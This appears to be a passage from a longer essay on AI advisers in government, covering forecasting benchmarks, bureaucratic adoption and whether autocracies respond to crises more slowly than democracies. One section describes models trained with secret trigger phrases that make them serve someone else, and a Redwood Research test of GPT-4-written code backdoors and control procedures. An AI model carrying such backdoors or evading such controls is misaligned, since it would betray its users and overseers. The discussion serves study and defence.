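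This part of the example is less convincing than the rest. Doctors in Wuhan had recognised the danger by the end of December 2019, and the police reprimanded one of them, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. Officials who suppress a doctor's warning can also keep it out of an adviser's data, and censored newspapers would not report it. The adviser in Beijing would have helped only if hospitals sent it their data directly.

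If the warning had got through, governments could have used AI advisers to decide which flights to stop and to check whether their contact tracing could contain the virus. Shulman blames the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the testing failures that followed in the United States, where the agency botched its own test while other laboratories could not use theirs. But the Food and Drug Administration imposed the rule that held up those laboratories, and relaxed it on 29 February 2020. A president with a trusted AI adviser would have seen how the delay was likely to affect the epidemic and the coming election, and whose objections to overrule.

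Through Operation Warp Speed, the American government paid companies to mass-produce COVID-19 vaccines before the trials had finished. Shulman thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much. European governments haggled over the price and, by his estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election, and an AI adviser could have shown him that challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might bring one months sooner. It could also have predicted delays, including those caused by committees that stopped for the weekend instead of deciding three days earlier, and identified which officials to replace and which rules to cancel.

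Fear of blame explains much of the caution. A politician who pays for a vaccine that fails looks foolish, while one who buys too little rarely gets blamed for the extra deaths. Shulman expects public AI advice to change this. If everyone can see that a system with a good record recommends the purchase, a politician can point to that advice if the vaccine fails, and will look much worse for ignoring it if things go wrong. AI advisers could also have helped voters later in the pandemic. A model that conservatives trusted, such as Elon Musk's Grok, might have persuaded some Republicans that opposition to vaccines was killing conservatives disproportionately.

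The example assumes that a president has a private adviser for winning elections and that the public has one for assigning blame. A leader might well want only the private one. Its advice would serve the public when good policy also won votes, as a fast vaccine probably would have in 2020, but good policy often doesn't win votes.

### Why leaders would want one

Shulman expects leaders in both the United States and China to want AI advisers, because either can lose power if they fail. Their allies or subordinates could build the system, or at least audit it, so they would not have to trust a stranger's. They could also act on the advice without first convincing the public. Every leader is short of people who are both loyal and expert. For example, Trump could not put a scientist he trusted in every office that could delay a vaccine, but AI could follow the work of all those offices.

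However, autocrats could easily corrupt their own AI advisers. Shulman imagines a ruling party that scores its officials for loyalty and uses AI to raise the scores. If sincere believers score highest, the system will turn officials into sincere believers, and some of them will later run the country. He thinks outsiders have limited ways to stop a regime determined to do this. Researchers could explain the danger so that rulers don't delude themselves by accident, and developers in freer countries could refuse to supply models for the purpose. He thinks very advanced open-source models are a harder problem because any dictatorship could use them.

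### How well AI forecasts

Sceptics doubt that anyone, however intelligent, can predict politics or the effects of a policy that hasn't been tried. Shulman replies that some people already forecast much better than others, so forecasting must be partly a skill. In 2020, for example, the people who best understood the new vaccines were more likely to expect them to arrive quickly, while many others looked only at how long earlier vaccines had taken.

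He accepts one limit. An AI system can learn from the careers of a million workers, because what happens to one is mostly independent of what happens to the next. But there is only one world economy. If developers train a model on the 2008 recession, they also give it much of the answer to questions about unemployment in 2009. Governments most need forecasts of recessions, wars and pandemics, for which history offers few separate examples. Language models also do worse in unfamiliar situations, as Farrell and Shalizi point out in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

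The best evidence on forecasting comes from public contests. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, which is

the average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, a leading model scored 0.117 in late 2024 and another scored 0.102 a year later. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017, and the institute, which runs the benchmark, projected that AI would catch up in November 2026.

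AI seems to have caught up early. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had beaten the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events that call for judgment. AI had already matched superforecasters in May on questions about statistics such as share prices and economic data.

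The institute describes the results as parity rather than victory. Its test found no statistically significant difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), which does not show that they are equally good. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this, though the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result.

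On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August beat that price after a correction for the number of tests, and at least 442 did worse. A ministry would often have no price to start from, because no market exists for most of its questions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that avoids the outdated baseline, because people and AI systems compete on current questions. Its spring 2026 round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. In the summer round, as Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). For a yes-or-no question, the score is essentially

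100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

using the probability each side gave to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had trailed by 20 points, which means they typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Four professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer.

So AI now forecasts roughly as well as the best people, at least on questions that resolve within a few months. A minister choosing between policies A and B needs to know something harder:

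P(good outcome if A) − P(good outcome if B)

If a government chooses policy A, nobody finds out what policy B would have done, so nobody can fully score a forecast that compared the two. An adviser could have an excellent record on elections and inflation and still be poor at comparing policies. Shulman proposes finding rules of reasoning that work on questions with known answers, then applying them to harder ones. One of his tests is whether a system given only the data available in 1900 could foresee quantum mechanics. Success would be good evidence of general judgment, but a minister would still have to assume that this judgment extended to tax policy.

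### Whether anyone would listen

Accurate AI advice helps only if people act on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment that gives some reason for optimism. Short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Shulman thinks that if just 5% of voters asked an honest AI system which party would leave them better off in four years, and switched their votes accordingly, politicians would have a strong reason to make people better off.

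Politicians may be less willing to use better advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get it from impartial experts, but choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. AI advisers could also lack impartiality if developers train them to confirm what users already believe. A company could instead train its model to question users' beliefs, but a minister with access to both kinds may well prefer the one that agrees.

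Politicians could also use AI advisers to gain political advantage. Shulman's interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that Democrats who were wary of a rapid vaccine in 2020 could have asked their own AI advisers how to delay it until after the election. Shulman replied that sabotage helps politicians only when voters blame the wrong people, and AI would help voters see who was responsible. He also thinks such a plan would appall many activists and politicians. This answers the worry about sabotage well, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between people who agree on the facts and want different things.

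AI advisers would also shift power within government. If a president knew exactly which officials to replace and which rules to cancel, agencies would find it harder to resist, whether they were obstructing a vaccine or upholding the law. Henry Farrell describes the appeal of this in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a Programmable Mutter article about the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk unofficially led in 2025. He writes that AI looks like an ideal way to control a bureaucracy to people who think that AGI is close and that a bureaucracy's duty is to carry out the leader's programme.

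### When the maker has a stake

Shulman imagines a government that asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI and gets a recommendation that suits OpenAI. The advice might be right, but the government would have good reason to doubt it.

Shulman proposes that people who distrust each other check separately. Computer scientists on the left and the right could each train a model purely to predict events accurately, then use interpretability techniques, which examine a model's inner workings, to find what it represents as true. If the results matched, people with no technical knowledge would have a reason to believe them, just as they have a reason to believe the dates for the dinosaurs because scientists of every religion agree on them. Agreement would be weaker evidence if both sides had started from the same company's model, since they could share its errors. His scheme allows them to do so, and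 most political groups can't afford to train a leading model from scratch.

Deliberate tampering is harder to rule out. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret phrase, and then serve someone else. Shulman said in 2024 that buyers had no dependable way to detect this, and that publishing the code wouldn't be enough, because people have managed to hide vulnerabilities in open-source software too. He urged governments to fund research on the problem, partly because a military contractor could use such a phrase to take control of the army's systems.

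Trust would be hardest to establish early on, when one company or country is far ahead. The leader may refuse to hand over its model because the model is its main bargaining chip. Shulman suggests that the weaker side use an AI it trusts to question the stronger side's AI, since following an argument is easier than coming up with one. The research group Redwood Research tried something similar with code. It had GPT-4 write programs with hidden backdoors and tested procedures for keeping the backdoors out, with partial success.

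### AI in government offices

Civil servants already use AI widely. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites a US government inventory that listed 3,611 uses of AI in April 2026, 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot. The inventory doesn't measure whether AI helps agencies make better decisions.

Two British trials came closer to measuring results. In late 2024 the government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months, and they reported saving 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own trial with 1,000 licences and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. In the tasks its evaluators observed, Copilot users made slides faster but less well, and analysed data more slowly and less accurately. Today's models are far more capable,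 so these failures may be out of date, but the gap between what staff reported and what evaluators could confirm is still a good reason to distrust surveys of time saved.

AI did better at a narrower task in 2025. A British government tool called Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, but officials would have needed far longer to read every response themselves.

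Legislators have also begun to use AI for drafting. In 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on stolen water meters that Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* describes as the first written entirely by AI. The councillor who had used ChatGPT to write it told his colleagues only after they had voted for it. Within about a year, the French government had built a model to help parliament handle amendments, and a fifth of state legislative staff in the United States reported using AI.

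American agencies have larger ambitions. According to Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, DOGE planned to have AI rewrite federal rules on a massive scale but had achieved few savings or successful automations by September 2025. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer told staff that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the rules only had to be "good enough".

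Faster drafting saves less time than one might expect. The EU's AI Act already had a complete draft on the first day of its 39 months. If AI speeds up a share a of the work by a factor of s, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

times as fast. Suppose analysis and drafting take up 40% of the time and AI makes them instantaneous. The process is then only about 1.7 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over at least 90% of the process, including most of the hearings, bargaining and votes. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit good decision-making even when leaders have superintelligent advisers.

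### More output or better decisions

Nick Caputo, a law scholar at Johns Hopkins University, is more hopeful about agencies. In *AGI's Bureaucratic Future*, he describes bureaucracy as society's way of "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". AI could improve all four, so he expects bureaucracy to survive powerful AI and perhaps grow. He also thinks AI could make agencies easier to scrutinise, because outsiders could follow their reasoning.

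The economist James Broughel (2026) replied in August, in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, that Caputo had described what agencies can produce but left out what their officials want. If an agency's incentives stay the same, AI may help it produce better-looking justifications for decisions it would have made anyway.

Broughel's main example is how American agencies make rules. Since 1946 they have had to publish most proposed rules, invite comments and consider them. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed 52 offices that write rules, almost all reported that comments had led to at least some substantive changes.

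A good comment used to require expertise and often a lawyer. Roughly speaking, people commented only when

v > c

where v is what they stood to gain and c the cost of writing. A polished, technical comment therefore suggested that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. AI pushes c towards zero, so polish no longer reveals much. Large companies have long buried agencies in technical material, and now almost anyone can. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal internet rules were fake.

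Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. In the same way, agencies that can't identify informed comments may discount them all, and knowledgeable people will stop commenting.

Broughel also doubts that AI would let outsiders see how agencies reach decisions, because the reasoning an agency publishes may not be the reasoning it used. In a note published with the reply, Caputo agrees that agencies might only appear open and that legal reform is probably necessary. But he thinks AGI could also change agencies' incentives, because Congress, courts and the public could use it to examine decisions directly.

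Broughel is probably right that polish will stop working as a signal, but agencies have other ways to judge a comment. If someone writes that a valve fails at a certain temperature, engineers can test the valve without knowing who wrote the comment or why. AI could find such claims in millions of pages. Caputo's overseers are a more doubtful remedy, since members of Congress might use AI mainly to attack agencies run by the other party. Neither argument shows that P would fall, because an agency that reads ten times faster but receives ten times as many comments takes as long as before.

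### When advice becomes the decision

An official who approves AI recommendations without considering them is no longer making the decision. This began well before today's models. Reason (2016) describes how the US government used a program to evaluate veterans' benefits claims and let human raters override it. Raters made 1.4 million decisions in 2014 and overrode the program in less than 2% of them. Managers who wanted faster approvals pressured raters to accept the automated result, and a supervisor would hear about any override. The program may have been accurate, but with this pressure on raters, nobody can tell whether they agreed with it or gave in.

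Time pressure would make this worse. An official with eight hours to review ten recommendations can spend 48 minutes on each. With 500, the official would still sign every decision under the same laws, but would have less than a minute to review each one.

Shulman's remedy for blame, making AI advice public, would add to the pressure to follow it. Public advice protects politicians who follow it and exposes those who don't to blame, which would have helped with vaccines in 2020. But it would also make bad advice risky to reject. A minister who overrules the adviser and turns out to be wrong could lose their job, while one who accepts a mistaken recommendation can point to the adviser's record. As politicians come to trust an adviser more, they will overrule it less often, which gives more power to whoever chooses its goals and data.

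AI advisers could restructure policymaking by displacing officials' judgment, even though people adopt them to avoid restructuring. Governments could slow this displacement by requiring officials to write down their own judgment before seeing the AI's, planting deliberate errors to test whether reviewers catch them, and no longer penalising officials who override the AI. These measures all take time, which a government facing rapid change will want to save, so it would have to choose which decisions deserve a real human check. Setting up that division would itself be a lasting change in procedure.

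### What governments cannot leave to later AI

If AI advisers keep improving, governments might be tempted to postpone difficult problems until the advisers are better. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept waiting on some problems, but think others will arise before better advisers are available. For example, a small group might use AI of only moderate ability to seize a country. Better AI could not then restore the balance of power, because the group would control that AI too. AI might also disrupt public debate before anyone has AI good enough to help govern the disruption.

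Some opportunities to shape international rules close early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last important space treaty had gone almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

Other measures, such as negotiating a treaty, training officials and replacing leaders, take years however good the advice is, because people can only do them so fast. The people in office when superintelligence arrives may therefore have won their positions years earlier. Shulman suggests holding elections more often if technological change accelerates tenfold or more. The US would first have to amend its Constitution, which fixes the length of terms, and the amendment process is very slow.

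A bargain over power has to come before anyone knows who will hold it. The United States and China could agree now that whichever of them builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Let u(x) be how much a country values controlling a share x of the world's future resources. A country would prefer a guaranteed fifth to a one-in-five chance of everything if

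u(0.2) > 0.2 × u(1) + 0.8 × u(0)

which holds when each additional share matters less than the one before. Once one country has won, it has no such reason to share. An adviser could explain this to the winner perfectly clearly, and it would make no difference.

Governments also have to prepare to use AI advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that in March 2025, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best models available to the public. Changing procurement and security rules takes time, as does learning when to trust a model. Qureshi (2026) therefore argues in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* for developing and introducing decision-making tools before the period when governments will need them most. During an intelligence explosion, introducing a tool even a few months sooner could mean having it before a crisis rather than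 after.

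## Whether rule by few copes better than rule by many

Even if all governments had good AI advisers, they would still differ in how many people must agree before they can act and in how freely everyone else can report problems. Autocrats should be quicker because they need less agreement, but they also hear less criticism, which should slow them down. Political scientists have tried to measure which effect is larger by studying government budgets and, since 2020, the pandemic.

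### Two hypotheses

Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017) set out two opposing hypotheses in *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes*. The institutional efficiency hypothesis holds that rulers with few checks adjust policy more smoothly because, once they know of a problem, they can move money towards it without first winning over a legislature, a court or a coalition partner. The informational advantage hypothesis holds that democracies adjust more smoothly because they learn of problems sooner, from newspapers, opposition parties, campaign groups and anyone else free to complain.

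Rule by few has sometimes coped better than rule by many, and sometimes worse. China opened a high-speed line between Beijing and Tianjin in 2008 and had about 40,000 kilometres of high-speed railway by the end of 2021. California's voters also approved money for a high-speed railway in 2008, but it has yet to carry passengers. Half a century earlier, however, during the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials who feared looking disloyal reported enormous harvests that didn't exist. The state took grain from the villages based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a major famine.

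A simple sum shows how the two effects can cancel out:

response time = time to detect + time to agree + time to carry out

Suppose a democracy needs 6 months to detect a problem, 12 to agree on a response and 6 to carry it out, or 24 months altogether. An autocrat who cuts agreement to a single month responds in

6 + 1 + 6 = 13 months

But if officials withhold the bad news, so that detection takes 18 months, the autocrat needs

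18 + 1 + 6 = 25 months

The autocrat saves eleven months on agreement, and loses the whole advantage once fear delays the news by more than that.

These numbers are invented, and in practice all three times vary. Democracies agree much faster when everyone can see the emergency. In March 2020 the US Senate passed a pandemic relief law worth about $2.2 trillion by 96 to 0. Autocracies often take longer than a month. *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism* (Chan and Zhao, 2016) describes constant bargaining among Chinese officials, who can make only small changes to current policy. The top leaders can force through radical changes but rarely do, because coercion has serious drawbacks.

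The calculation also leaves out how quickly governments correct their mistakes. China's leaders introduced the one-child policy around 1980 and enforced it in a way few democracies could have. By the early 1990s, Chinese women were having too few children to replace the population, yet the policy lasted until the end of 2015.

Baumgartner and colleagues attribute autocrats' slowness to notice problems partly to incentives. Every government ignores problems below some level of urgency. An elected leader can ignore one until voters threaten to switch sides, which carries little risk for each voter. An autocrat can often ignore it until people are ready to revolt, and because revolting could get them killed, the problem has usually grown much larger by then. Autocrats do try to find out what people think. East Germany's secret police kept files on millions of people, and the Kremlin relies heavily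 on polls, but people who fear punishment have good reason to lie to pollsters and informers.

Fear also affects officials inside the government. Olga Shvetsova, a political scientist at Binghamton University, points out that superiors in an autocracy may punish a local official for reporting a problem or for dealing with it without permission. The safest course is to wait and hope it goes away. The officials in Wuhan whom Shulman wanted to help with AI advisers were in roughly this position. Shvetsova also defends the overlapping layers of government in many democracies, which look wasteful but let one layer act when another fails.

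### Neglect followed by lurches

Researchers can rarely observe how long a government took to notice a problem, so they look for signs of late detection in its budgets. A government that notices problems early should make many moderate changes, while one that notices late will leave most spending alone for years and then change it dramatically. This second pattern is the punctuated equilibrium that Watney expects in American AI law, and each sudden change is called a policy punctuation.

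Suppose the need for flood defences grows by 2% a year. An attentive government raises spending by about 2% every year. An inattentive government changes nothing for nine years, then raises spending by 22% after a flood. Both end up at the same level of spending, but people in the inattentive country have lived behind inadequate defences for most of a decade.

A statistic called kurtosis picks up this pattern. It is

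the average of ((x − m) / s)^4

where x is one year's percentage change, m the mean change and s the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the changes spread. The fourth power makes rare, very large changes count for far more than ordinary ones. A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. The inattentive government's ten years of flood spending come to 8.1. If it had waited twenty years before its one big increase, the figure would be 18.

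A single extreme year can distort kurtosis, so researchers prefer L-kurtosis, a version that depends less on extreme values. It is 0.123 for a bell curve and rises towards 1 as budget changes become more uneven, with many tiny changes, few moderate ones and occasional huge ones.

A high figure is a sign of neglect only if problems mostly build up gradually. If a war or a banking crisis arrives overnight, even a well-informed government should change its budget suddenly. Vetoes can also cause sudden changes, because they block small adjustments until the pressure becomes overwhelming. The budget figures therefore can't show directly why a government was late, but they can show whether budgets jump more in autocracies or democracies, and the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about that.

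### What the budgets show

Baumgartner and colleagues looked for countries that had been freer at some times than at others. Comparing a country with itself rules out many other explanations, such as culture. For Russia, Turkey and Brazil they used the yearly ratings of Freedom House, an American organisation that grades countries as free, partly free or not free. For Malta they compared direct British rule with the period when the Maltese ran their own colonial government. Several of these countries had severe inflation, so the researchers measured each change in spending against the growth of the whole budget. If spending on schools rose by 10% in a year when the total rose by 7%, they counted that as a 3% increase.

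| Country | Less free period | L-kurtosis | Freer period | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2004–2006, 2010–2014 | 0.515 | 1998–2003 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 1970–1972, 1979–2004 | 0.706 | 1973–1978 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 1972–1985, 1995–2001 | 0.354 | 2002–2010 | 0.321 |
| Malta | 1827–1921 | 0.652 | 1922–1936 | 0.569 |

In all four countries the budget was less jumpy in the freer period. Malta's figure fell further, to 0.483, in 2001–2011, long after independence. The results were similar with several other ways of classifying regimes, and without the years of economic turmoil in Brazil and Turkey.

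They conclude that the evidence strongly supports the informational advantage hypothesis. "Strongly" seems too generous, because the differences are modest. Turkey's budget was also jumpier in its freer years than Russia's was in its less free ones, so something about the country mattered more than the regime. Brazil's gap is only 0.033, and its ordinary kurtosis moves the other way, from 87 in the less free years to 231 in the freer ones. The table also doesn't really compare autocracy with democracy. Brazilians were electing their presidents in 1995–2001, which counts as a less free period here, and Russia is the only one of the three rated countries with any years rated "not free".

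Autocracies may also hide some of their spending. Baumgartner and his colleagues think a regime would be more likely to conceal a large, unpopular change than a small one. If so, the true figures for autocracies would be even higher, though the researchers admit they have no evidence for this.

Hungary provides a longer test, because it has had a monarchy, a right-wing authoritarian regime, communist rule and, since 1990, an elected government. Sebők and Berki (2018), in *Punctuated equilibrium in democracy and autocracy*, assembled 2,580 spending figures from 1868 to 2013. They too found less kurtosis under democracy. But Hungary's regimes governed in very different periods, with world wars and hyperinflation in between, so comparing them within one country controls for less than it appears to.

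Chan and Zhao calculated L-kurtosis for the budgets of 28 Chinese provinces and autonomous regions between 1995 and 2012. The average was 0.87, higher than any figure in the earlier literature. They cite 0.37 for Britain's national budget, 0.54 for that of the United States, and about 0.4 for American states. Hong Kong's figure fell from 0.713 in the period from 1946 to 1985, when the colonial government answered to almost nobody locally, to 0.49 in the period from 1985 to 2007, after it had introduced some elections.

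Chan and Zhao also compared the Chinese regions with one another. They used labour disputes as a sign of unrest, because China's leaders worry a great deal about organised workers. Regions with more disputes per person tended to have budgets that changed less abruptly, though the correlation was fairly weak (−0.276, statistically significant). Their explanation is that provincial leaders learn about problems from disputes, and that where workers are quiet, leaders hear little until a problem is serious enough to threaten them.

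Other explanations are possible. Guangdong, which has one of the lowest figures (0.659), is an industrial coastal province and one of China's richest. Industry brings labour disputes, and a rich province can pay for small adjustments that a poor one has to postpone. China also has an official complaints system that handles more than ten million complaints a year, although officials often make complaining difficult or risky.

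The gap between Britain and the United States supports the efficiency hypothesis, at least among democracies. Britain's Parliament has far fewer ways to block a government than Congress has to block a president, and Britain's budget changes more smoothly. In 2019, Bryan Jones, Derek Epp and Baumgartner tried to fit these findings together. They treated large punctuations as a sign that a government adapts badly, and identified four causes: obstructive rules and habits, weak incentives to deal with problems, centralised power, and a lack of varied sources of information. Autocracies tend to have the last three all at once, which made their effects hard to separate.

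However, a state can reduce the number of people who have to agree without reducing the number who are free to speak. Britain, for example, has few vetoes and an outspoken press. A government that needs to respond faster to AI would do better to copy this combination than copy China. It would have to choose carefully which vetoes to drop, because, as Baumgartner and his colleagues note, many of the procedures that slow democracies down also bring in information. A committee hearing delays a bill but may also be where legislators first learn that it won't work.

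### Who locked down first?

Budgets change once a year, so they provide little evidence of how governments handle emergencies. In *Policymaking in Times of Crisis*, a collection of 15 studies, Baumgartner and Chaqués Bonafont (2026) conclude that an account of policymaking is incomplete unless it also holds in a crisis. COVID-19 is the obvious test, because nearly every government faced the same virus within a few months.

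Studies of how quickly democracies responded to COVID-19 seem to conflict. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) found that among members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, governments with stronger democratic structures were slower to adopt measures such as closing schools and restricting travel. *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022), which followed 173 countries from January 2020 to October 2021, also found that democracies were slower to bring in lockdown measures, and that they chose milder ones. But *Regimes, leaders, and lockdowns* (Hallerberg and Wehner, 2025), which used data on 188 countries, found that democracies locked down faster than autocracies.

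The choice of countries may explain part of this. Nearly all OECD members are democracies, so Sebhatu's group mainly compared stronger democracies with weaker ones. If, for example, autocracies took 20 days to lock down, weak democracies 10 and strong democracies 14, a study of democracies alone would correctly find that the stronger ones were slower. A study of the whole world would also be correct in finding that democracies, at an average of about 12 days, were faster than autocracies.

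Redlin's sample was almost as wide as Hallerberg and Wehner's, so their results most likely differ because they measured different things. Hallerberg and Wehner looked at the initial lockdown, while Redlin tracked how strict the rules were day by day for almost two years. An autocracy that locked down late but then kept very strict rules could look slow in Hallerberg and Wehner's study and forceful in Redlin's.

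The comparison also depends on the date from which researchers start counting. If they count from a country's first reported case, they leave out the time the government took to detect the disease or admit to it. This favours autocracies, because a regime that hides its first cases for three weeks and then locks down in two days appears to have taken two days. If they count from the same date for every country, the three weeks are included. Most of the detection time in the response-time sum comes before the first report, so counting from that report mainly tests the efficiency hypothesis.

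On balance, Hallerberg and Wehner's result is the best evidence on who acted first, because their study covers the most countries and is designed to deal with reverse causation and biased samples. It doesn't show that democracies would have acted first without outside information. By February 2020, newspapers and the World Health Organization were reporting the outbreak every day, so any ruler could read about it. Sebhatu and his co-authors found that governments largely copied one another, and that stronger democracies were more sensitive to what other countries did. Copying saves time on detecting a threat and makes agreement easier, since a minister can point to Italy as an example, but it works only if another government has already acted and made the right choice.

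Hallerberg and Wehner also tested whether the people in charge made a difference. It mattered little whether leaders were scientists, women or populists, although supporters of rule by few often assume that a capable leader with a free hand would act sooner. Countries with a doctor as health minister were less likely to lock down at all. Hallerberg and Wehner suggest that having a doctor in the post may have helped hesitant leaders justify delay.

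### Speed and results

A fast lockdown is not necessarily a good one, and a government that kept changing its rules may have been responding closely to the virus's spread. *Evaluating punctuated equilibrium dynamics within a crisis context* (Shafi and Mallinson, 2023) examined weekly policy changes in 166 countries over three years. It found no overall difference between democracies, partial democracies and autocracies in how punctuated policy was. Policy everywhere went through small cycles of sudden change followed by stability, roughly as one would expect if a visible, shared emergency gave every ruler much the same information.

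Shafi and Mallinson (2025), in *Policy performance in crisis*, asked whether policy that changes in sudden jumps led to worse results. In ordinary times, a sudden change suggests that a government has neglected something. In an epidemic, they argue, small, careful steps may instead be the sign of failure, because infections can double within days. Across 80 countries, they found no evidence that those whose policy changed more in jumps had more cases or deaths in 2020. In one version of their analysis, those countries had fewer.

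They report that federal countries averaged 69.2 deaths per thousand people, compared with 4.5 in countries with little regional authority, and that the United States had 351. A rate of 351 per thousand would mean that COVID-19 had killed about a third of all Americans. The number matches the country's total COVID-19 deaths in 2020, in thousands, so the figures seem to be totals, not rates, and to be higher for federations because many of them are large. Countries ruled by a single party averaged only 0.8, but this depends on what their governments chose to report. China's official total for 2020 was under 5,000. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million deaths worldwide by the end of 2021, almost three times as many as governments had reported.

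China's later policy closely resembles the pattern in the budget studies, in which neglect is followed by a sudden large change. The government kept its "zero-COVID" rules through most of 2022, although the Omicron variant spread so easily that lockdowns could barely contain it. In late November, protests broke out in several cities. On 7 December the government dropped most of the rules, when many of the oldest people had not had a booster dose. It later acknowledged about 60,000 hospital deaths in just over a month, and outside estimates were many times higher. A democracy could have made the same mistake, but its opposition would have pressed for an exit plan throughout the year.

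### AI and the stability of closed states

AI could change how well either kind of government copes. Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk firm Eurasia Group, argues that it helps closed states. In *The J Curve* (2006), he described very closed countries as fairly stable, countries that start to open up as much less stable, and the most open countries as the most stable. In the early years of the internet, closed states looked vulnerable because citizens could suddenly talk to each other. Bremmer thinks that mass data collection, and now AI, have reversed this by strengthening whoever holds central power. A government that can follow everyone's movements, messages and payments can identify trouble early and reward obedience as well as punish dissent.

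There is good evidence for part of this. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and three co-authors studied local unrest in China and government purchases of facial recognition. After protests, local authorities bought more of the technology, and later unrest was lower in places that had bought it.

This makes rulers safer, but it does not make them better at policymaking and may make them worse. If Chan and Zhao are right, labour disputes are among the few signals that lead Chinese provinces to adjust policy before a crisis. A province that used AI to prevent disputes without dealing with the workers' complaints would lose that signal. Its leaders would have more quiet years, followed by a larger policy change. Bremmer's argument and the informational advantage hypothesis can both be true, because AI could help a regime survive its mistakes while making it slower to notice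 them.

### Learning from frightened people

Bremmer's supporters could reply that AI surveillance would replace the lost signal. If software can read every message in a province, the ruler shouldn't need a strike to learn that wages are too low.

*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 *Foreign Affairs* essay by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that machine learning can mislead autocratic governments because their data come from people who are afraid. Citizens don't write what they think, and officials report what their superiors want to hear. A system trained on this material will wrongly show that the government's policies are popular and successful. When the government acts on that finding, people respond to the new policy by hiding their views further, and their behaviour becomes the next round of data. Farrell, Newman and Wallace expect autocrats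 to end up with a false consensus that looks scientific, which could make them more dangerous to other countries as well as to their own.

A small calculation shows why more data would not help. Suppose 30% of people oppose a policy, but only one opponent in ten dares to post about it, while every supporter does. For every 100 people, 3 opponents and 70 supporters post. The share of posts against the policy is

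3 / (3 + 70) ≈ 4%

Suppose 40% of citizens oppose the government, but only one in ten of them says so in public. An AI system that reads a hundred million posts will report 4% opposition with great confidence, while a human official who reads a hundred might suspect that something is wrong. If the government then becomes harsher and only one opponent in twenty speaks up, measured opposition falls to 2%, and the harsher policy appears to have worked.

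The essay was mainly theoretical, but later research supports its central mechanism. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang used Chinese censorship data to test how well AI identifies posts that censors would want removed. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurate the AI became. It did worst during political crises, when people started to write what they really thought and the training data contained few examples of such posts. Adding more data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem.

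Censorship also affects the models that people use for advice. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked language models from China and from other countries political questions about China. The Chinese models more often refused to answer, and made more mistakes when they did answer. A ministry could ask a company for a version without the refusals, but it would be harder to restore facts that censors had removed from the training data years before.

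Autocrats have some ways to learn what their citizens won't tell them. Yang found that data from freer countries improved the censorship system, so a regime can get some of the missing information from abroad. Chinese journalists have long written confidential reports for senior officials about matters they can't publish. Physical measurements can also expose false reports. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite records of how bright countries are at night, and estimated that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35%. With an AI system that analysed satellite images, electricity use and payments, a ruler could catch officials lying about a factory or a harvest, which might have saved millions of lives in China in 1958.

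So AI should help autocrats detect problems that leave physical traces, but help much less with problems that somebody has to report. A satellite can show that a data centre is running at full power, but not that an engineer inside has seen a model behave strangely and decided not to mention it.

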